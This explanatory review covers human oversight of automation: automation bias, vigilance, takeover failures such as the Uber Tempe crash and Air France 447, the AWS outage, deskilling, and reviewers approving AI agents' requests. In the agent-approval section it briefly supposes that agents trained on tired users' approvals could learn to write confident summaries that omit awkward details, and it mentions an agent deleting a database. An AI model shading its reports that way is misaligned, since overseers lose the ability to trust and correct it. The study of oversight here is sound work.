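Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A *d′* of zero means the person can't tell faults from normal cases, and a higher value means they can tell the two apart better.

Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Her *d′* is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56. If she starts to require stronger evidence before stopping a request, she might stop 50% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. Her *d′* is then 0 − (−2.58) = 2.58, almost the same. She can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, but she now misses five times as many harmful ones.

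Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2007 that when targets are rare, people mainly shift towards answering "nothing there", while their ability to tell images with a target from those without one stays about the same. A clearer display might therefore help less than expected. The researchers had more success with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and participants learned immediately whether they had been right.

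### Following the machine instead of checking

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for another six. The researchers told the students who had the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

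Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without an aid missed 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 65% of its six wrong prompts, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, the students thought the aid caught about 81% of events, when it really caught 94%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain these mistakes. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

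The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct, and about 6 fewer right among the 12 events where it was wrong. If an error caused by the aid did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the aid would have increased the total harm.

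Experienced pilots have made mistakes similar to those of students in a simple simulation. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, though they said afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

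AI has the same effect on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

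| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Rare errors can't explain this, since almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. A long, uneventful watch can't explain it either, because the radiologists had to rate every image. The experiment compared ratings made with right and wrong suggestions but didn't compare them with ratings by radiologists working alone, so it can't show whether a real AI system with fewer errors would help or harm radiologists on balance.

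The problem may also be less specific to machines than the term "automation bias" implies. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a colleague. Those who received inaccurate advice performed roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whichever label it carried. Hearing a senior doctor's opinion first could therefore bias a physician in much the same way.

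### Whether training and warnings help

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who were taught that people rely too much on automated aids, and how this leads to errors, followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 for students given the usual instructions. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

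None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no prompt. This makes sense, because a person who doubts a prompt has to check only one gauge at that moment. To catch an event without a prompt, they have to keep checking every gauge while nothing seems to be happening.

Adding a co-pilot did not help either. This may be partly because the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on, but people also tend to put in less effort when they share responsibility. A company that adds a second approver should not assume that the two will check independently.

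Later research mostly supports these results. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Experiencing a failure seems to work better than being warned about one. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and two colleagues, participants who had seen the automation fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

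### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the car as a Volvo in which Uber had installed its own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

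The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reported. At about 44 miles an hour, it was then roughly 110 metres away. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

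The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because false detections could make the car brake hard. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the car would only slow gently and sound an alarm. The alarm came about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

At firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at its travelling speed. To stop in time, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have had to notice Herzberg about three seconds before the impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash. Braking at that rate from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have been too late to stop the car, but it would have cut the impact speed from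 39 miles an hour to around 16.

The operator of Uber's self-driving car had been operating it for about 19 minutes before the crash, according to the NTSB. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that cameras showed her looking away from the road for at least five seconds directly before the collision. Police believed she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip", as The Nation Thailand reported. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

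Uber had also removed or weakened other protections. The Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software drove the car. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The company banned phones at the wheel and said it spot-checked camera footage, but it could not give investigators any record of when it had checked for phone use.

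Given Skitka's results, a second operator might not have watched the road any better, but would have made it harder for the first to stream a show unnoticed. The operator broke a rule that others may have kept, so the crash does not clearly show that attention inevitably fades. But Uber relied mainly on one person's attention to guard against its software's mistakes, in a job that gave her little to do. Investigators faulted the company for lacking adequate ways to deal with operators' inattention. The NTSB also urged federal officials to check whether companies that test self-driving cars monitor their operators' attention.

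### Approving an agent's requests

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions is in the loop, so the agent has to wait for their answer. Unlike in Tempe, looking away does not let a harmful action through. The danger is that the reviewer approves the request without reading it.

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. In a year of 250 working days, she sees 50,000 requests, including 50 harmful ones, or about one every five working days. If she stops 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, as in the earlier example, she misses five harmful requests and wrongly stops almost 5,000 harmless ones. If she becomes more reluctant to stop requests, and stops only 50% of harmful ones and 0.5% of harmless ones, she misses 25 harmful requests but wrongly stops only about 250 harmless ones. Her colleagues will notice the thousands of delays she no longer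 causes well before anyone notices the 20 additional bad approvals. She also has only 2.4 minutes for each request, even if she does nothing else for eight hours a day.

Published approval rates are scarce and come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people using Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. This does not show that they had stopped paying attention, because if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer who objected only to harm would approve 99.9% of all requests. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be a useful measure of attention, but it can't be calculated from the overall approval rate.

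Anthropic's other figures suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have stopped approving every step to concentrate on the steps that looked wrong. Supervisors can catch a mistake this way if it is visible and unfolds slowly, but not if the agent deletes a database in nine seconds.

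The work itself may also discourage careful review. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors had to give feedback on a minimum of only five conversations a week, but they found the task repetitive and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, but they remained unsure whether the work mattered. The study was small and did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

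### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, AI ethics researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who supervise agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires, and current agents make this worse. An agent produces long records of its reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Users have to follow these records while doing their own work, and after many approval requests they stop looking closely at what they approve.

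Experiments on automation bias and monitoring support part of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. There is less evidence that supervision itself erodes people's skill over time. Loss of skill is slower than the lapses of attention in the experiments above, so it needs separate evidence. Several of the studies they cite concern people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, not people who reviewed an agent's work, and some of the other evidence is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues did not test reviewers. To test their central claim, researchers would have to measure how many planted errors the same reviewers catch at the start and after months on the job.

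Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and leave out awkward details, making the next review even harder. The mechanism is plausible, since people are known to prefer AI systems that agree with them, but they present it as a risk and give no example of it happening.

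Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while its plan is still under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. This second argument is weaker, because Anthropic's figures suggest that users do change their habits with experience, though the figures don't show whether the new habits are safer.

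They argue that better explanations may not solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and busy people rarely read them closely. They still think better tools can help, and they propose changes to both the software and how companies staff the work.

Many of the software changes that Mitchell and colleagues propose make reviewers think before they approve. A reviewer could record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. This addresses the problem in the mammography experiment, where radiologists saw the suggested rating as they made their own. The reviewer could also answer a question, such as what evidence would change her mind. Skitka's "Verify" prompt failed, so this may also fail, though a question that requires an answer is harder to ignore than a word on a screen. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that slow them down.

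Other proposals would reduce the number of decisions. An agent could complete a batch of related changes and show them together, or ask for approval only outside agreed limits. Software could check anything that doesn't need judgement. If that software is another AI model, the company has to be careful what it asks. Shin gave four models written descriptions of scans that contained both a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, the models mentioned the other problem in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, although they nearly always reported it when asked for all significant findings. An AI model asked to check only for leaked passwords could similarly miss a deleted database.

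Staffing proposals include breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks, which should help most with fading attention. Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to choose reviewers who understand the work and don't benefit from approving it, and drop targets that reward volume. Uber's operator might have been more alert if she had rotated out of the car more often, but that would not have made up for the missing emergency braking.

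They also suggest planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to luggage scans. If a company planted two harmful-looking requests a day among the reviewer's 200, she would face 40 tests in 20 working days, compared with about four real harmful requests. The company could then estimate how many harmful requests she catches, and give her a break or more training if the number fell. Each planted request would have to do nothing if she approved it.

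Planting two canaries a day would still make only about 1 request in 90 harmful, and Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets when targets were about that rare. Canaries at that rate are therefore better for measuring attention than for restoring it. Short practice sessions with many planted errors and immediate feedback might restore more attention, but they would take time away from reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers this way is also a form of workplace surveillance, because managers could use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot the planted requests without getting any better at finding real ones.

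## Why taking over from failed automation goes wrong

A reviewer who catches a harmful request only has to refuse it. Someone who takes over a running process has more to do, and the process keeps changing in the meantime. They have to notice that the automation has failed, understand the state of the process, choose an action and carry it out. The process then needs time to respond. The takeover works only if

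time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + time for the process to respond < time until harm

Suppose a valve sticks open and a vessel will overflow in 20 minutes. An operator takes 3 minutes to notice, 8 to find the cause, 2 to decide what to do and 3 to shut off the flow by hand. The level stops rising a minute later, 17 minutes after the valve stuck, so the vessel doesn't overflow. If she has only been watching the process and needs 15 minutes to find the cause, the total becomes 24 minutes and the vessel overflows, although she made no mistake.

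People don't always take these steps in order. They often act before they understand what has happened, and a wrong action can make the harm happen sooner.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People find it hard to understand and control a process after only watching it, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the best-known experiment on it in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. Some worked without it, and some only saw its recommendations. For others, the system acted if they agreed, acted unless they vetoed its choice, or decided by itself. The system then failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

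Participants who had left the decisions to the system were slower to decide after it failed than those who had worked by hand all along. They also had lower situation awareness (knowledge of what is happening and what it implies). They took in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant. Participants who had kept some part in the decisions lost less situation awareness.

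Participants found the task about equally demanding at every level of automation, so workload doesn't explain the result. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing a route themselves have to work out how the traffic information affects it, but they can skip that work when they watch a program choose. The experiment was also far too short for anyone to lose a skill through lack of practice, so even a worker who does the job by hand every week could struggle to take over after an hour of watching.

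### How the degree of automation matters

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work in a stage or took over a later stage. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

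| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve ordinary performance but worsen recovery from breakdowns. The evidence that it reduced workload was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlations measure only how consistent the effects were, so a correlation of −0.34 could come from a small loss of performance or a disastrous one.

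People appeared to perform much worse after a breakdown when the automation had been choosing actions rather than only analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. For a reactor, a program that forecasts the temperature is the safer kind, and a program that recommends a valve setting is the riskier kind. An AI agent that picks and carries out its own actions is much more automated than either.

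The −0.90 is less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear from their listed results to have measured manual performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her colleague Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The line falls elsewhere in an earlier experiment. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested 30 people on a simulated control task. Recovery suffered when people no longer carried out the actions themselves, but automating the choice of action was associated with better situation awareness.

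Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, though the three experiments with experienced operators showed no clear difference. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such experiments to predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. The safest conclusion for a plant manager is that an operator who still makes some of the decisions will probably take over better than one who makes none. The manager would have to measure how much better at the plant.

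### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars with conditional automation, which drive themselves in some conditions. The driver can do something else but must take over when alerted. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. Drivers typically took about 4.5 seconds to resume control, or about 6 seconds if they had been reading. Times ranged from about 2 seconds to 26. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds and more than 800 metres in 26.

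The slowest drivers matter most for safety. Suppose half of all drivers take over within 5 seconds and about one in six needs more than 8. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for reaction times with a long tail of slow ones, about 7% of drivers will not have taken over by the end of a 10-second warning. Extending the warning to 15 seconds cuts that to about 1%. A designer who planned for the average of 5 or 6 seconds would think a 10-second warning was ample.

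Average takeover times also vary widely between studies, as Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) noted after comparing 129 of them in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted the driver with sound or vibration, and when drivers had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were longer when drivers were holding a device or looking away from the road. They found no consistent effect of age. Times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a distraction that slows the typical driver probably delays the slowest responses even more.

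Some of Eriksson and Stanton's slow drivers could probably have taken over faster, because they had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues recommend studying drivers' ability to take over separately from their motivation. But earlier practice makes drivers faster, so experiments may underestimate how long takeovers take on the road. Drivers in an experiment may face several takeovers in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car may go months without one.

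In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that individual drivers could take much longer than average to take over, and that collisions come from these outliers. They also pointed out that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can grab the wheel within two seconds and steer into the next lane without having looked at it.

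### The loss of Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders, which search teams recovered from the seabed 23 months later.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storm clouds. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

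A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. But at this point the aircraft's only fault was in its speed readings, which all recovered within about a minute. The crew mainly had to keep the nose angle and engine power near normal and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

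The stall warning had sounded briefly at the start. It began again 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set full power and kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft reached about 38,000 feet before it began to fall. When the captain returned, just over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was dropping at about 10,000 feet a minute.

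The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The warning depends on readings of the wing's angle, which the computers reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose again, which silenced it.

The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had much less time to save it. In less than a minute, the aircraft left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally. BEA thought that by the two-minute mark, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. The captain came back with almost three minutes left before impact, probably too late to help.

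### Four causes of the failed takeover

The investigators of the Air France 447 crash found that the pilots lacked skills mostly because they had never learned them, although people often cite the accident as an example of pilots losing their flying skill through reliance on the autopilot. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand or deal with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. In the thin air at cruising height, an aircraft is much closer to a stall and large control movements are more dangerous.

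Lack of practice may have made this worse. An internal review at Air France found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly. But we can't tell from this accident how much skill the two co-pilots had lost, because nobody had earlier measured how well they flew.

The displays were a second cause. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. Instead, the pilots saw a rapid series of messages about the consequences, including one that gave a maximum speed but no minimum. This may have made the pilot at the controls fear flying too fast, which would explain why he raised the nose and at one point reduced power. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it reappeared and indicated a climb. Another alert sounded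 for 34 of the 46 seconds before that warning. No instrument showed the angle at which the wing met the air.

The third cause was surprise. The investigators considered it normal for any crew to be startled when the autopilot disconnects during a quiet cruise phase. Simulator training had not prepared the co-pilots for that surprise, because trainees more or less know which failures are coming.

The crew also coordinated poorly. The captain had left without clearly saying who was in charge, though he had implicitly chosen the less experienced co-pilot. Neither co-pilot said what he was trying to do. On an Airbus, each pilot has a small stick at his side that the other can't easily see, so the second co-pilot could not readily tell that his colleague was still pulling up. At one point the second co-pilot took control without announcing it, and the first took it back without announcing it either.

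BEA studied earlier incidents in which other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Like the crew of Air France 447, they had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and nearly all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. Yet none of the known incidents had involved a large departure from the flight path. Poor displays and gaps in training can therefore explain why the crew of Air France 447 did not recognise the problem, but most crews with the same handicaps had kept their aircraft under control. The long climb set this flight apart. BEA attributed the first pull on the stick to surprise and a lack of training, but could not establish why the pilot kept pulling.

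Practice in flying by hand at high altitude would probably have helped most in the first minute. After that, a clear message about the airspeed or a visible sign of the stall might have helped more. Better airspeed probes could have made the takeover unnecessary, and Air France had begun replacing the type on this aircraft two days before the crash.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how engineers had to take over from failed automation on the night of 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs reach it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns the network addresses of DynamoDB's machines. The list of machines changes constantly, so conventional software updates the directory automatically.

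One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, put the newest list into effect. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the current one. That night one Enactor was badly delayed, and by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, so it replaced a newer list with an old one. Another Enactor was clearing away old lists at that moment and deleted the one that had just come into use.

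This left an empty record at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find the database. It also prevented every Enactor from applying a new list, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They traced the problem to the directory within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure.

The rest of the recovery took almost twelve hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had gradually lost its registrations for them. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that they expired before it could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines, and had restored the registrations by 5:28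 a.m. Automatic health checks then began removing working equipment from service because a backlog of network updates had delayed its network settings. Engineers switched off the automatic removals at 9:36 a.m. AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m.

The engineers could recover because the failed system stayed mostly unchanged while they worked on it. An empty directory record is no harder to fill after an hour, whereas a stalled aircraft keeps falling while its pilots think. Virtual servers that were already running kept running. The engineers had time to find the cause instead of guessing. They could slow the flow of work, try one remedy at a time and see what it did, and turn off automation that was making things worse.

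The delay still did harm. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Some hospitals or shops may depend on such services at a critical moment. But this kind of harm grows with the length of the outage, so a repair after three hours is still much better than one after ten. Staff do not always have that much time to repair software. Knight Capital's staff were also repairing a live system, but they were losing about $10 million a minute.

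The AWS recovery was slow for reasons other than lack of attention. The failure had disabled some of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair, so they had to get those working first. Each repaired service then released a backlog that overloaded the next. The engineers also worked cautiously on the server system, because a wrong step could have caused new problems. This account comes from Amazon, which didn't report how experienced the engineers were or whether they had rehearsed such a failure, so it is unclear how much their skill mattered.

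Afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect, which suggests it had another way to keep the addresses current. It also began building tests that put the server system through its recovery process, so engineers could find faults before the next outage.

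## How skills fade, or never form, when AI does the work

The AWS engineers had hours to work out how to repair their system by hand. Extra time helps much less if someone can no longer do the work or never learned it. To find out how common this is, researchers measure unaided performance, or how well people do a task without the automated aid.

People can perform poorly without AI for several reasons. One programmer used to find faults in code easily but can't any more after leaving that job to an AI agent for three years, which is called deskilling. Another has worked with an agent since her first day and never learned to find faults herself. A third still knows how, but when the agent is down he doesn't try very hard because he expects it to be back tomorrow. All three might get the same score on a test taken during the outage.

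Researchers need an earlier measurement of the same person to show that a skill was lost, and a comparison with similar learners who trained without AI to show that it never formed. If someone is just putting in less effort, that should change soon after they have a reason to try. The distinction also matters to employers, because a programmer who isn't trying needs motivation rather than a training course. A programmer who has lost a skill is better off than one who never had it, because people usually relearn a forgotten skill faster than they first learned it.

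AI help can quickly reduce the effort people make. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better with AI help, but then did worse without it and gave up more often. They probably hadn't forgotten how to read or reason during the experiment, so reduced effort is a likelier explanation. Liu suggests that AI leads people to expect immediate answers. That expectation could also cause a lasting loss, since people learn many skills by persisting with problems they can't solve at first.

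*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. But people may be poor judges of their own decline, so performance tests are better evidence.

### How fast unused skills decay

Winfred Arthur and three colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles in the standard review of skill decay, published in 1998. People who had gone more than a year without practice performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after such a gap does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training.

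People kept physical skills better than mental ones, and speed better than accuracy. This is a problem for people who supervise AI, because AI mostly takes over mental work and supervising it requires accuracy.

The review can't be used to predict how much skill an experienced worker will lose, because many of the studies tested people who had only recently learned a task and then did not practise it at all. A chemical plant operator with 20 years of experience has practised far more, which slows forgetting, and still sees the process every day. Pilots are a closer comparison, because they stay in the cockpit while the autopilot does most of the flying.

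### Which flying skills pilots keep

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some struggled to keep track of their position or choose the next navigation step, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had broken.

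Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these mental tasks. This suggests that pilots can keep some mental skills by following what the automation does. But the study can't show which came first, since pilots with weaker skills may also find it harder to follow the automation.

Pilots' manual control suffers somewhat. Matt Ebbatson and three colleagues found in 2010 that how airline pilots moved the controls in a simulator was related to how much they had flown by hand very recently. They measured these control movements as well as the usual accuracy in following a flight path, because a pilot may stay on the path only by working harder.

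The largest of these studies, by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann in 2016, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots. Each flew a landing approach by hand, without the flight director's guidance. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, who take off and land much more often. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school did.

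These results are compatible, because a skill can become less precise and still be good enough. Casner's pilots may have flown slightly worse than they once had without making serious mistakes. The comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots get little practice partly because they make few landings, and they would still make few even if they flew every one by hand.

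The three studies show differences between pilots with more and less practice. None followed the same pilots for years, so they can't show how fast any one pilot's skills declined. The results fit the general finding that mental skills are more fragile than physical ones. An airline that had its pilots practise only moving the controls would leave out the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

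### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most widely discussed evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

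Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The doctors had been practising for almost 28 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the periods before and after the introduction, each about three months long. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

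The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 0.69 times the odds before the introduction.

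The main weakness is the before-and-after design. The study had no group of doctors who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, the centres saw more patients after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because they could take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

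The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, and though the researchers adjusted for age, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of all the patients. The doctors may also have hurried, with nearly twice as many patients to examine. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considered this an important omission. Zhou also noted that the study didn't make clear whether the centres had randomly assigned all the later patients to examinations without AI.

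The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If the patients were similar and the doctors' skills intact, doctors using AI should have found adenomas in well over 28.4% of examinations, but they found them in only 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain the low rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because some of the doctors working without it had already lost skill by using it on other days.

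The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest before AI. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because a doctor or centre with an unusually high rate over three months, partly through luck, will probably have a lower one in the next three. This can explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it can't easily explain why the average fell too.

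It is also unclear how much harm the fall would have done. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, at almost exactly the same rate per examination as before. But these are rare, so the study could have missed a substantial change. The doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight afterwards, too few to compare.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors had not necessarily lost a skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after 28 years of practice, especially for people who still did the examination without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without AI, which sounds more like reduced effort than lost skill. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them, and another in which readers of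 mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker may search less actively when working without it.

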